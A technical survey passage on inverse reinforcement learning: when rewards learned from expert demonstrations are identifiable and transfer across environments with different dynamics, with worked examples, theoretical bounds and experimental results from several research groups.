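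Principal angles extend the angle between two lines or planes to surfaces of any dimension. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one surface and a direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest available from directions at right angles to the ones already used. Here the first angle is always zero, because both surfaces contain the direction that adds a constant to the reward. The second measures how well the two environments together determine the reward up to that constant, and it is above zero exactly when the pair passes the rank test.

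For the two streets, the second angle is 42° if switching never works in the second environment, 2.7° if it fails half the time (d = 0.5) and 0.03° at d = 0.01. Even frequent failures can therefore produce only a small angle. Two environments with very different dynamics can also have parallel surfaces, in which case the second adds no information about the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example in which the robot lands in a given state with probability 0.75 in one environment and 0.25 in the other, whatever it does.

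### Transfer anywhere and transfer nearby

The first of their two transfer theorems covers an expert watched in two environments. Suppose the expert's behaviour in each is within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward. Then in any environment with the same states and actions, the transfer error is at most

ε̂ ÷ [ ησ sin²(θ₂/2) ],

where θ₂ is the second principal angle, and η and σ are constants that depend on the task and on how random the expert is. For the two streets, dividing by the squared sine multiplies the error by about 8 if switching never works, by 1,800 at d = 0.5 and by 16 million at d = 0.01.

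The other theorem covers a reward learned in one environment. Its transfer error elsewhere is at most

(2/η) × the larger of 2ε̂/σ and D² sin²(θmax),

where θmax is the largest principal angle between the old environment and the new one, and D is the greatest distance between any two rewards the engineer allows. A small angle is now an advantage. At d = 0.01 the second street environment is almost useless for working out the reward, but a reward learned in the first should work well there.

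Skalse and Abate, by contrast, proved that transfer can fail even between nearly identical dynamics. The results appear to differ because of D, which limits the size of the rewards. Without that limit, candidate rewards can be arbitrarily large, and so can the shaping they contain. A large enough potential then turns a tiny change in the dynamics into a large error.

The theorems are more useful for identifying what matters than for estimating how much data an engineer needs. For the usual soft-optimal expert, the first bound contains the factor exp(2R/((1 − γ)λ)), where R is the largest reward allowed. With R = 1, γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, this factor is e²⁰, or about 485 million. It grows as the temperature λ falls and the expert makes fewer mistakes. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and describe the worst case.

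The researchers tested the theory on a 6 × 6 grid with wind. On each move, the wind pushed the agent one extra square with probability β. One expert had a north wind and the other an east wind, both with the same β, which ranged from 0.01 to 1. For each of ten randomly generated rewards, the learner received between 1,000 and 1,000,000 recordings per expert, each 100 steps long. The researchers then tested the learned rewards in a south wind with β = 1 and on a windless grid with its controls rotated, so that "right" moved the agent down.

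Stronger wind made the second principal angle larger, and the learned rewards transferred better to both test environments. The effect was greater with the rotated controls. More recordings brought the learned reward closer to the true one, but the method needed a great many even for a map of 36 squares. The researchers suggest building the reward from a few features, so there are fewer numbers to estimate.

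### When the whole reward is unnecessary

Some parts of a reward cannot be learned, however many experts are observed. Rolland and colleagues prove this for tasks that include an exogenous variable, one that changes independently of the agent's actions, such as the weather. A delivery robot's owner may prefer sunny days, but the robot cannot affect the weather, so the preference never shows in how anyone drives it.

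It would not affect the robot's driving either, so Rolland and colleagues ask for less than full identification. Every reward that fits the expert's behavior in the first two environments gives the best policy in a third if and only if watching the expert in the third would rule out none of those rewards. This condition can also be checked by comparing the ranks of matrices. In the corridor, the open and blocked versions together support transfer to a building where the exit from X jams half the time, but not to one where Y is blocked.

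In a 400-state grid where the wind direction was part of the state, the reward was never fully identifiable, but four experts with different wind patterns were enough to train an optimal policy for other wind patterns. A fifth expert added nothing. The result was similar in an economic model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates by itself. Two environments gave a rank of 552, short of the 799 needed for full identification, but the reward still transferred to a third environment with much larger fluctuations. Two environments determined the reward exactly when it was restricted to a weighted sum of three known features.

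### Learning from surprises

So far, the learner has received its recordings before acting. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017), one person and one learner face a long series of tasks. The person has a fixed reward for each state, unknown to the learner, which covers general preferences such as courtesy to pedestrians. Each task adds its own known reward, such as one for parking the car. The person wants to maximize the sum of the two rewards, and the learner knows each task's dynamics.

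If the learner can design the tasks, it can find the unknown reward by binary search. Choose one state as a reference, with reward 0. From every other state, the person can either stay for ever or move to the reference state and stay there. Suppose the person's unknown reward for grass is −0.3, from a possible range of −1 to 1:

1. With no task reward, the person leaves the grass, so its reward is at most 0.
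2. With a task reward of 0.5 for being on grass, the person stays, so the unknown reward is at least −0.5.
3. With a task reward of 0.25, the person leaves, so the unknown reward is at most −0.25.

Each task halves the range, and seven tasks bring the error below 0.01. The search runs in all the states at once, so a larger map needs no more tasks. The person makes no mistakes here, so the learner can't measure the size of a preference by how often they make mistakes, and it uses the known task rewards instead. Amin and Singh showed in an earlier paper that a slightly more complicated search works when only the dynamics change.

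The learner usually cannot choose its tasks, and Amin and colleagues allow an adversary to choose them. In each task the learner proposes a policy, and the person checks it. If the policy falls short of the best possible one by more than ε, this counts as a surprise, and the person demonstrates the right behaviour.

The learner keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere in the space of rewards, that is certain to contain the true one. It plans with the reward at the centre. After a surprise, it knows that the person's policy beats its own under the true reward, although its own looked at least as good under the central one. This rules out half the ellipsoid. The learner then draws the smallest ellipsoid around the remaining half and continues from the new centre. The volume shrinks with every surprise but can never fall below a certain size, so the number of surprises is at most

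2k(k + 1) log(4√k / ε),

where k is the number of unknown reward weights. With three terrain types and ε = 0.1, that is about 100 surprises, however many tasks there are. With 100 weights it is about 121,000. Some dependence on k is unavoidable, because an adversary can test the weights one at a time and force a number of surprises proportional to k log(1/ε).

The bound does not limit when the surprises come. An adversary could set the same task a thousand times, and the learner would handle it by copying the first demonstration. The adversary could then send the learner to a district with lava, when it may still have learned nothing about lava. If the person checks the plan before the robot moves, the surprise only requires the person to give a demonstration.

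In a more realistic version, the learner acts first and the person objects to individual actions. The person then demonstrates from the state where the learner went wrong, since a demonstration from the start might never reach that state. For the same reason, DAgger collects the expert's answers at states the learner visits. Single demonstrations are noisy, so the bound on the number of surprises grows by a factor of roughly 1/ε². Amin and colleagues say a fault the person doesn't notice arguably shouldn't count as a mistake. That seems too generous when the harm only becomes apparent later.

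### What the expert has to be like

These results depend on an accurate model of the expert. Amin and colleagues assume a person who always acts optimally. The other theorems assume a soft-optimal expert whose temperature we know in both environments. In the two-street example, suppose the expert really has the rival reward but is slightly more erratic in the second environment, with a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1. The log-odds there are 0.9/1.1 = 0.82, exactly what the true reward predicts at d = 0.5. The policies then match in both streets, so no number of recordings could reveal the mistake. People may well become more erratic when their commands start to fail.

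Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend their guarantee to experts who depart from the model by a limited amount. With two environments, the extended guarantee adds four times that amount to ε̂ and divides the sum by the same small squared sine as before. More recordings do not reduce the added term. Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that people do not follow the idealised model. Their results hold for a wider family of formulas for the expert's randomness, but they leave open whether any of these formulas describes people better.

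The environments must also have the same states and actions, and the learner must know or estimate the dynamics in each. The learner can learn nothing about gravel from a second district that has none, however different its streets are. The theorems do not cover a robot with different joints. Within these limits, a laboratory can often create a second environment easily, for example by changing the friction or the mass of an object. Demonstrations are harder to obtain because each one takes a skilled person's time, so Villin and colleagues treat the choice of environments as a separate problem.

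## A hundred mazes: choosing where the expert demonstrates

Suppose a laboratory can rearrange its test floor in a hundred ways, but its skilled operator has time for only a few dozen demonstrations. Villin and colleagues ask which layouts the operator should drive in. Their learner has a fixed list of environments that share states, actions and reward but differ in dynamics. In each round it picks one environment and receives one or more demonstrations there from a soft-optimal expert. After the last round, it must return a single reward. Its score is that reward's largest transfer error across the environments on the list.

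### What a demonstration can reveal

A demonstration helps to determine a reward weight only if a different weight would have changed what the expert did. Suppose a robot stands at a junction with grass on one side and gravel on the other, and the expert chooses grass with probability p. At temperature 1, the choice gives p(1 − p) units of information about the difference between the two weights. That is 0.25 if the expert is equally likely to choose either side, but only about 0.01 if the expert chooses grass 99 times in 100, because a small change in the weights would then hardly affect the choices. The junction gives no information about the weight for pavement, because pavement isn't one of the options.

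Villin and colleagues extend this to whole trips. For an environment P they define the information matrix

H(P) = (1/λ) × E[ A(τ) A(τ)ᵀ ],

where λ is the temperature and τ is one of the expert's trips. The vector A(τ) has one entry per feature. At each step it adds how much more of that feature the expert can expect after choosing the action than before. For any change v to the reward weights, the number vᵀH(P)v measures how strongly the expert's behaviour in P responds to it. The response is zero if v is potential shaping, or if it affects only states that the robot cannot reach in P.

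Adding up the matrices of all the environments visited so far gives the total information H. The information gain of visiting P next is then

g(P) = the largest value, over all v, of vᵀH(P)v ÷ vᵀHv.

It is large when P has a lot to add about some part of the reward that earlier demonstrations barely touched.

Suppose the list contains ten districts. Nine have only junctions between pavement and grass, and the tenth has only junctions between grass and gravel. If the learner visits them in turn for 100 rounds, it sees 90 demonstrations of the first choice and 10 of the second, so the tenth district has a gain of 1/10 and the others have a gain of 1/90. A learner that always picks the district with the largest gain sees 50 demonstrations of each choice, which leaves no gain above 1/50. The bound on the transfer error is proportional to the largest remaining gain, so picking districts this way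 makes the bound five times smaller for the same amount of the operator's time.

### Two phases

The learner cannot compute these gains exactly, because they depend on the expert's probabilities and therefore on the unknown reward. The algorithm works round this in two phases:

1. Visit the environments in turn for a fixed number of rounds.
2. Estimate the reward from all the demonstrations so far, by adjusting the weights until a soft-optimal policy collects about the same features as the expert did.
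3. Use the estimated reward to estimate every environment's gain.
4. Request demonstrations in the environment with the largest gain, then go back to step 2.

In their main experiments, Villin and colleagues replace the largest ratio with a log-determinant, which counts the gains in all directions instead of only the largest gain. The same guarantee holds for both.

### An error that shrinks and a bias that does not

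Let N be the total number of demonstrations. If the first phase collects enough information and uses at most half the rounds, then with high probability the transfer error in every environment on the list is at most of the order of

d*d / N,

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of independent reward directions that the listed environments reveal between them, and d* is d adjusted for how noisy the demonstrations are. Doubling the demonstrations roughly halves this bound, whereas halving Abbeel and Ng's takes four times as many.

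The number of environments affects only the first phase. For a learner that always cycles through the environments in turn, the same analysis gives a bound of d* times the number of environments, divided by N. In the district example, active selection reduces a factor of ten to a factor of two. If rearranging the floor is slow, the operator can give many demonstrations per layout without weakening the bound. When a trip has 100 steps, that limit is at least 10,000 demonstrations per layout.

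For an environment P that is not on the list, the bound has a second term:

d*d / N + g⊥(P) × B².

B is the greatest length the engineer allows for the vector of reward weights. The factor g⊥(P) measures how strongly behaviour in P depends on reward directions that no listed environment reveals. If none of the ten districts has lava, another thousand demonstrations there will not help a robot that must later decide whether to cross lava. Villin and colleagues call this term the transfer bias. It is zero in a new district where the robot cannot reach lava. Otherwise the learner cannot reduce it by choosing well from the list, and someone has to add an environment with lava.

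This short form of the bound omits a large factor that multiplies both terms and grows exponentially with the sine of the largest angle between the directions that matter in P and those the list reveals. At the settings of the experiments below (100-step trips and a temperature of 0.05), a sine of only 0.001 makes that factor greater than 10¹⁷⁰. The theorem usefully separates the two sources of error, but it predicts their size only when the list covers everything that matters in P.

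### Ten random environments

Villin and colleagues first used lists of ten randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions, where every state–action pair had its own reward weight. When all ten environments revealed the same things about the reward, every method did about equally well. They also built "uniformly diverse" lists, in which every pair of environments differed to a similar degree, and "arbitrarily diverse" lists, which mixed near-duplicates with isolated environments. After 100 demonstrations, they tested each learner in 1,000 unseen environments. The table gives the transfer error in the worst of these, multiplied by 100.

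| Learner | Environments where it saw the expert | Uniformly diverse list | Arbitrarily diverse list |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRL, active from the start | Chosen by gain | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| IRL, two phases | In turn, then by gain | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| IRL, round-robin | In turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL, fixed | One | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behaviour cloning | One | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| RIME (robust imitation) | Several | 4.91 | 24.47 |
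| GAIL | One | 26.62 | 96.06 |

RIME trains one policy to imitate experts from several environments and uses it in every test environment. The IRL learners and GAIL instead use their learned rewards to compute a new policy for each test environment.

With a single training environment, the learned reward did worse than the cloned policy on both kinds of list, the opposite of what the traditional argument for IRL predicts. Learned rewards did better only when the learner had watched the expert in several environments. On the uniformly diverse lists, variety alone gave even RIME's single policy most of the improvement.

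Which environments were on the list also mattered more than how they were chosen from it. Taking turns on a uniformly diverse list gave an error of 3.15, while the best choice from an arbitrarily diverse list gave 12.63. Pairwise angles do not explain this difference. The second principal angle between environments averaged about 2° in the uniformly diverse lists and 33° in the arbitrarily diverse ones, so by that measure the arbitrarily diverse lists should have determined the reward better. The explanation may be that ten environments can together cover what no two of them cover well.

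The active learner visited the environments about equally often on the uniformly diverse lists. On the arbitrarily diverse lists, it concentrated on the five environments most like the rest and the one least like the rest.

### The mazes

The other experiment used mazes on a 7 × 7 grid. The agent started in the top left corner and earned a reward for waiting in any of three goal cells. Each list had 100 mazes, from nearly empty to heavily walled, and in about a third of them walls cut off every goal.

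A learner that selected actively from the start needed 20 demonstrations to reach the worst-case error that round-robin reached with 100. The two-phase learner matched it after about 60 demonstrations. Active selection also beat round-robin on lists of 5 and 20 mazes. Because the researchers made each maze by adding walls to the one before, many neighbouring mazes were probably near-duplicates, which favours a learner that can skip some.

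The active learner often picked mazes that nobody could solve. A soft-optimal expert that has plenty of room to move but cannot reach any goal chooses its actions uniformly at random. This behaviour is informative because the learner starts with no idea which cells carry a reward. An expert that valued one of the reachable cells even slightly would linger there, so random wandering indicates that they are all worth the same. Each choice also carries the most information when all actions are equally likely. In a solvable maze, the expert walks to a goal and stays, so most of the demonstration concerns that one cell.

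### Why the first phase did not help

The theory needs the first phase because the gains depend on the reward, and estimates of them are reliable only once the estimated reward is close to the true one. The amount of information the proof requires grows with the fourth power of the trip's length. At the experiments' settings, collecting it would take more than four million rounds, but the budget was 100, so the guarantee covers neither version of the learner as tested. Villin and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement is conservative, and in practice they use a third of the budget for the first phase.

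On the arbitrarily diverse lists, even a first phase of this length raised the worst-case error on the training environments by roughly 15% compared with having none. Using half the budget for it raised the error by up to 30%, and using all of it roughly tripled the error.

Villin and colleagues suggest that active selection may explore well enough without help. If the learner has seen nothing about gravel, its total information in that direction is almost zero, so any district with gravel has a very large gain, however bad the current reward estimate is. A variant that picks all its environments in advance, computing the gains as if the reward were zero everywhere, partly supports this explanation. On the arbitrarily diverse lists, its best version reached an error of 12.64 in unseen environments, level with the active learner. But it did worse than round-robin in the mazes, where the learner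 seems to need its early demonstrations to choose later mazes well.

### Designing environments by regret

An earlier method chooses environments by how badly the learner would do in them. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep a probability distribution over the rewards that might be true. For each environment they find the policy with the smallest average regret over those rewards, and then choose the environment where this smallest regret is largest:

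max over environments of ( min over policies of the average regret ).

Suppose the goal, worth 1, is equally likely to be in the left room or the right room, and the robot has time to visit only one. With both doors open, any policy goes to the wrong room half the time, so the smallest average regret is 0.5. With the right-hand door bricked up, the robot can only go left. It reaches the goal if the goal is on the left, and no policy can reach it on the right, so the regret is zero either way. The rule therefore leaves both doors open, and the expert's next trip shows which room has the goal. If this smallest average regret reaches zero in every available environment, planning with the average of the remaining rewards is optimal in all of them.

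Kleine Buening and colleagues tried this in mazes with three goals and some lava. After two demonstrations in each of three designed mazes, the learner had found all three goals and the lava strips. A learner that watched the expert in one fixed maze found only the nearest goal, and one that used random mazes also missed some. The researchers remark that random walls can make a maze unsolvable, and that such a maze yields "no information at all". Villin and colleagues' result contradicts this for a soft-optimal expert who still has room to move, though an expert walled into a corner would reveal little.

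For larger tasks, Kleine Buening and colleagues combined the rule with AIRL, using one state-only reward g for all environments and a separate shaping term h for each. The learner could choose from 20 variants of each task and received 50 demonstrations in total. The researchers then trained new policies on the learned reward in 10 further variants. In the scores below, 100 is the expert's level and 0 is a random policy's.

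| Task | Designed environments | Random environments | One environment | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 | 22 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 | −6 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 | −14 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 | 130 |

Designed environments beat a single environment on every task, but they clearly beat randomly chosen environments only in the maze. The spread on Swimmer was wide, and random choice was slightly ahead on the other two tasks. On Swimmer, the cloned policy outscored both the expert and every learned reward, even though the researchers had changed gravity and the robot's body.

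The method also takes a lot of computation, because the number of policies it has to train grows with the square of the number of rounds. A run with five rounds took between half a day and a full day on one machine. Villin and colleagues estimate that choosing from a list of 100 at round 100 would mean solving on the order of 10,000 planning problems. Their own rule reuses policies already computed for the reward estimate. It also transferred better in their test on unseen environments, with errors of 2.86 and 12.63 on the two kinds of list, compared with 3.32 and 16.52 for environment design.

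### Small worlds and a known temperature

Villin and colleagues' largest world had 49 cells, and a program played the expert in all their experiments. Their reward is a weighted sum of features that the engineer knows in advance. They suggest learning the features with a neural network and applying the method to its last layer, but have not tried it. Each reward update requires computing an optimal policy for every environment visited so far, which is quick on a small grid but could take days for a simulated robot.

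The guarantee also assumes a known temperature. The error from a wrong temperature grows with the square of the mismatch, but the proof covers only small mismatches. With the experiments' settings and a reward vector of length 1, the assumed temperature would have to be right to about five parts in a million for the proof to apply, which is more precise than any engineer could measure for a human expert.

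### When several rewards remain

Sometimes there is no second environment to choose, and the learner has to act while several rewards still fit the data. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose making the choice that minimizes the worst-case loss over those rewards.

In the blocked corridor from earlier, suppose only the true reward and the advantage reward remain as candidates. Going left loses 6 if the true reward is correct and nothing if the advantage reward is. Going right loses nothing in the first case and 2 in the second. Going right has the smaller worst loss, so the robot avoids the dead end without knowing which reward is correct. Going right three times in four reduces the worst expected loss further, to 1.5.

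Lazzati and Metelli argue in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) that this caution can be excessive and that the worst case is generally hard to compute. They recommend planning with the average of the rewards that fit. For a soft-optimal expert, those rewards differ only in their shaping, which has one free number per state. They let each number range equally far above and below zero, so the shaping terms cancel in the average and leave only the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities.

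This is AIRL's reward with the shaping left in, which would send the robot into the blocked corridor. Lazzati and Metelli ran simulations on 10 × 10 grids where the arrow commands moved the agent backwards, and under the resulting policies the agent tried to replay the expert's actions. They acknowledge this weakness and defend the reward as the choice with the smallest average error when the engineer has no other information, but that average gives equal weight to many rewards that no real expert would have.

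A practical advantage of the worst-case approach is that it also measures how much the learner still doesn't know. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, only estimates how much better one given policy is than another. In their example, a simulated person called Alice gives six pieces of feedback about driving past objects on a road. Under the rewards consistent with that feedback, the difference between two policies ranges from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL returns the midpoint, 0.2, which cannot be wrong by more than 0.82, while an estimate from an arbitrary reward in the same set could be wrong by 1.64. The true difference was 0.39. Since the range includes both positive and negative values, an engineer would know that six pieces of feedback were too few to tell which policy Alice preferred.

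## Different dynamics in practice: a robust learner and a sepsis simulator

A learner can prepare for the worst plausible dynamics as well as the worst plausible reward. Viano and colleagues propose a way to do this when the learner has one batch of demonstrations and knows its own dynamics but not the expert's. Hao and colleagues treat an easier case, in which the engineer has records of the outcome of each action in both environments.

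### What a small change in dynamics can cost

Viano and colleagues first measure how far apart two sets of dynamics are. For each state and action, they add up the absolute differences between the two probabilities of every next state. The distance d is the largest of these totals and can be at most 2. Suppose braking stops a robot with probability 0.95 in one environment and 0.90 in the other, and the robot otherwise rolls on. The probabilities of stopping and of rolling on each differ by 0.05, so d = 0.1 if no other state and action has a larger total.

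The learner uses maximum causal entropy IRL, which looks for the most random policy that visits every state as often as the expert did. The same calculation produces reward weights that explain this policy. The method needs only the states the expert visited, not the actions.

Viano and colleagues compare this learner with an ideal one that watched an optimal expert in the learner's own environment. They prove that

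|V(ideal) − V(learner)| ≤ γ|R|d / (1 − γ)²,

where |R| is the largest absolute reward in any state. With γ = 0.9, |R| = 1 and d = 0.1, the bound is 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.01 = 9. Discounted totals lie between −10 and 10 in this case, so a change of five percentage points in one probability could cost nearly half the range.

The proof is short because the reward depends only on states, so a learner that matches the expert's state visits earns the same total reward as the expert. The ideal learner earns the best possible total in its own environment. The loss is therefore the difference between the best possible totals in the two environments. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) in the bound reflects the number of steps at which the environments can behave differently, and the other reflects how long each difference can affect later rewards.

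### Steering into the canal

Suppose a robot drives along a canal towpath. It can keep to the path or steer into the canal, and once in the water it cannot climb out. It earns 1 for each step on the path and −1 for each step in the water. The expert drove in wet weather, when the robot slid into the canal with probability 0.05 per step however well the expert steered. The learner drives in dry weather and never slides, so d is again 0.1.

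The expert's expected total was about 3.8. The learner never slides, so it could earn 10 by staying on the path. But to match the expert's visits, it has to steer into the canal on purpose at 5% of steps, as often as the expert ended up there, which lowers its total by 6.2.

Viano and colleagues give a similar example in which only the first step is risky. With these numbers, the loss in their example is 0.9, a tenth of the bound. They call the bound tight because of this example, but the example alone shows only that the loss can grow in proportion to d. The towpath example does support calling the bound tight, because if the chance of sliding falls to 0.1% per step, the loss is 0.178 and the bound is 0.180.

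Tightness here means only that no smaller multiple of the same formula would cover every task. A typical task may lose far less than 9. The distance d is the largest change for any state and action, so black ice on a single street the robot never uses raises d as much as black ice everywhere, even though it doesn't affect the robot's performance.

A small d also guarantees less than it seems to. With γ = 0.99 and d = 0.1, the bound on the loss is 990, which rules nothing out because totals can only range from −100 to 100. To guarantee a loss of at most 1 with γ = 0.9, d can be no more than 0.011, or about half a percentage point in the braking example. An engineer who builds a simulator of the expert's environment and matches the expert there could use this figure as a target for the simulator's accuracy.

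The bound also assumes an optimal expert. Viano and colleagues' version for a soft-optimal expert adds more than 900 to the original 9 when there are four actions, which makes it useless at these settings.

### When no policy can match the expert

With the weather swapped, the expert drove on a dry path and the learner drives on a wet one. The expert never entered the canal, but the learner will sometimes slide into it under any policy, so no policy can match the expert's visits. More generally, a matching policy would earn the same total reward as the expert, so matching is impossible whenever the expert earned more than the learner's best policy can.

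Viano and colleagues express the problem as a set of linear equations, which require the learner's action probabilities to add up to 1 in each state and to produce the right number of visits to every state. An engineer can check whether the equations have a solution by comparing the ranks of two matrices. A matching policy can exist only if they do, but a solution doesn't guarantee one, as their theorem claims it does, because the equations allow negative probabilities. On the wet towpath, the solution is to keep to the path with probability 1.053 and steer into the canal with probability −0.053.

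Failing to match the expert may do no harm. On the wet path, the learner keeps raising the weight on the path, so it stays on the path as well as it can, which is the right behaviour. The earlier case is worse because the learner reproduces the expert's accidents even though it could avoid them.

### A game against an opponent

To stop the learner from imitating accidents, Viano and colleagues attribute them to an opponent. During training, a player chooses the robot's action with probability α, and the opponent chooses it the rest of the time. Training repeats these steps:

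1. For the current reward weights, compute a policy for each side. The player seeks a high reward while staying fairly random, and the opponent always takes the action that is worst for the player.
2. Work out how often the two of them together visit each state.
3. Raise the weights of states that the expert visited more often than they do, and lower the weights of states that the expert visited less often.

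When the visits match, the engineer discards the opponent and deploys the player alone.

With α = 0.95, this solves the towpath problem. The opponent steers into the canal whenever it has control, which accounts for all the expert's slides, so the player can match the expert by keeping to the path at every step. It then loses nothing when it drives alone. If the opponent has control only 2.5% of the time, it accounts for about half the slides. The player has to supply the rest by steering into the canal at 2.6% of steps, and so loses 3.75.

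Viano and colleagues prove that the loss vanishes when the opponent's share of control, 1 − α, equals d/2, but only for their own example. Their general bound for the robust method adds 2(1 − α)|R|/(1 − γ)² to the original bound, raising it from 9 to 19 with the numbers above. They acknowledge that this guarantee is weaker than the ordinary method's, although the robust method can have the better bound when no policy matches the expert.

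The opponent is also less powerful than the worst dynamics at the same distance, because it can only choose among actions the robot already has. For example, it can steer the robot into the canal but can't change where the canal is.

### Where robustness helped and where it cost something

Viano and colleagues tested the method on four grid worlds with a reward for each square and on a fifth, ObjectWorld, where the reward depended on the distance to coloured objects. In ObjectWorld, the learner represented the reward with a neural network. The researchers added noise to each environment by sending the agent to a random square with some probability at each move, ranging from 0 to 20% for the expert and from 0 to 10% for the learner.

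As the expert's environment became noisier than the learner's, the ordinary method's scores fell roughly linearly, while the robust method's scores stayed close to those of a policy computed from the true reward. When the expert's environment was less noisy than the learner's, the ordinary method generally did well, as the towpath example suggests. The robust method sometimes did slightly worse in that case because it had trained against interference that was absent from the demonstrations.

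A stronger opponent helps the player tolerate a larger mismatch in dynamics but lowers its score when the mismatch is small. In one set of tests, the learner's noise was 5%, and a player trained with α = 0.95 kept its score until the expert's noise passed 10%. A player trained with α = 0.9, which makes the opponent stronger, kept its score until 15%, but it scored lower than the first player when the expert's and learner's noise levels were within five percentage points of each other. The main comparison uses the best of four values of α, and choosing it requires scores on the true reward. An engineer without that reward would have to estimate the expert's dynamics and set 1 − α to about half the estimated distance, as Viano and colleagues recommend.

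Another test used a continuous task in which an agent had to cross a square from one corner to the opposite one while avoiding the middle. With some probability, the agent moved a step towards the middle regardless of its chosen action. A robust version of another IRL method, relative entropy IRL, outperformed the ordinary version over five runs. The test favours the robust version, because noise that pushes the agent towards the worst region behaves much like the opponent. None of the tests involved a moved wall or a damaged limb.

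An engineer who can obtain demonstrations in several environments has less need to imagine an opponent. *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics* (2022) introduced RIME, the robust imitation method in Villin and colleagues' comparison. In one test, RIME trained a single policy on three sampled dynamics, and the policy was measured at 21 settings between 50% and 150% of a physical parameter's normal value. In each of eight tasks, its lowest score was between 73% and 97% of its average over that range. In another test, a simulated four-legged robot trained with RIME at two strengths of gravity did better midway between them than a policy specialised for a single environment did at its best. All these settings lay between the extremes used in training, so the results show that RIME can interpolate, which is easier than coping with gravity stronger than any in training.

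### Choosing one reward from many

Hao and colleagues consider an engineer who has recordings of an expert in one environment and recordings from another environment that can come from any policy. Neither set includes rewards. The two environments have the same states and actions but may differ in dynamics, discount factor and temperature.

The expert's behaviour leaves one number per state undetermined in the reward. Hao and colleagues settle it by fixing the average reward, in each state, of a chosen policy they call the anchor. In the simplest case, the anchor always takes the same action, such as giving a patient no treatment, and the engineer supplies its reward g(s) in each state s. The expert's choices then determine the rewards for all the other actions. Economists often do this by setting the reward for doing nothing to zero.

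A wrong anchor can ruin transfer. In the blocked corridor, suppose the engineer assigns zero reward to going left at S and to the only available action in X, Y and G. The recordings then imply a reward of −2 for going right. Together, these values make up the advantage reward, which sends the robot into the dead end with a transfer error of 6. More recordings would only make the estimate of −2 more certain.

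In medicine, an anchor of zero for no treatment would mean that an hour without treatment is no worse for a dying patient than for a healthy one. Hao and colleagues suggest using historical data instead to set the anchor to the average outcome under standard care in each state. They leave open which anchor is right and study how best to use limited data once the engineer has chosen one.

### Two steps or one

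Hao and colleagues estimate the reward and plan in the new environment together, which they call coupling. The obvious approach is to estimate the reward from the expert's recordings first, then treat it as known when planning. With that approach, any imperfection left over from the first step becomes an error in the reward, which the second step cannot detect.

Let a₀ be the anchor action. The calculation uses three equations:

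q₁(s, a) = log π(a | s) − g(s) + γ₁ × average of q₁(s′, a₀)

r(s, a) = q₁(s, a) − q₁(s, a₀) + g(s)

q₂(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ₂ × average of V₂(s′)

The first average is over next states s′ in the expert's environment, and the second is over next states in the new one. q₁ is an intermediate quantity used to convert the expert's action probabilities π into a reward r. The new policy depends on q₂, the value of each action in the new environment. V₂ is the value of a state in that environment under soft-optimal behaviour.

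With limited data and an approximate fit, q₁ will not satisfy its equation exactly. Write b₁ for the amount by which the right side of the first equation exceeds the left, and b₂ for the same gap in the third. The sequential estimator makes b₁ small, fixes r and then makes b₂ small. Near the correct solution, the coupled estimator behaves as if it were solving

b₂ + M b₁ = 0,

where M is the matrix that translates a gap in the first equation into a correction to the reward. Nobody has to add this term by hand, because it follows from solving the equations jointly.

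For example, suppose the correct reward for antibiotics is 1, but the fitted q₁ implies 1.5. The sequential estimator plans with 1.5. In the coupled estimator, M b₁ is −0.5, which cancels the excess.

The cancellation covers only this leftover misfit. Wrong transition probabilities for either environment still cause errors in both estimators. Errors in the estimated probabilities of the expert's actions also affect the results, unless the engineer adds a further correction that Hao and colleagues derive. They also note that coupling won't do better on every dataset, because it has to solve a larger problem.

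### What the recordings have to cover

The guarantees for both estimators depend on coverage, meaning that the recordings must contain enough examples of the situations that matter.

The recordings from the new environment must cover the states and actions that the best policy there would reach. The expert's recordings must cover the results of repeatedly taking the anchor action. When the anchor is no treatment, they must include patients who go untreated for several steps in a row, and a good doctor may have very few of those. Coupling also needs the expert's recordings to cover what the best policy in the new environment would reach. The sequential estimator needs the expert's recordings to cover everything in the new environment's recordings.

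These conditions limit the ratio between how often the new policy uses a treatment and how often that treatment appears in the recordings. If the best new policy spends 10% of its time on a treatment that makes up 0.1% of the recordings, the ratio is 100, and the bound on the squared error grows roughly in proportion to this ratio. If the treatment never appears in the recordings, the ratio is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds.

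Even with good coverage, the guarantees improve slowly as data is added. The bound on the squared error in q₂ shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of recordings, and the bound on the policy's shortfall in inverse proportion to the fourth root. Halving the bound on the shortfall therefore takes 16 times as much data from both environments.

### The sepsis simulator

Hao and colleagues tested both estimators on a simulator of sepsis treatment that Michael Oberst and David Sontag published in 2019. A simplified version has 128 patient states and eight actions, one for each combination of antibiotics, ventilation and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Each episode lasts 20 steps. The reward is +1 when a patient becomes well enough for discharge and −1 when at least two vital signs are abnormal.

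A program played the expert, following a soft-optimal policy it had computed for these outcomes. The researchers then created the new environment by slightly altering the transition probabilities, which put it at a distance of 0.052 from the original by Viano and colleagues' measure. They also raised the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.975. The learner had between 2,500 and 12,500 episodes from the expert and 25,000 from the new environment, where a mostly expert policy acted at random 20% of the time.

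The table gives results for 2,500 expert episodes, averaged over 100 runs, with regret measured in the new environment.

| Temperature in the new environment | Estimator | Regret | Squared error in action values | Squared error in state values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Sequential | 0.171 | 5.41 | 83.4 |
| 0.05 | Coupled | 0.168 | 3.17 | 6.7 |
| 0.2 | Sequential | 0.0595 | 4.06 | 72.8 |
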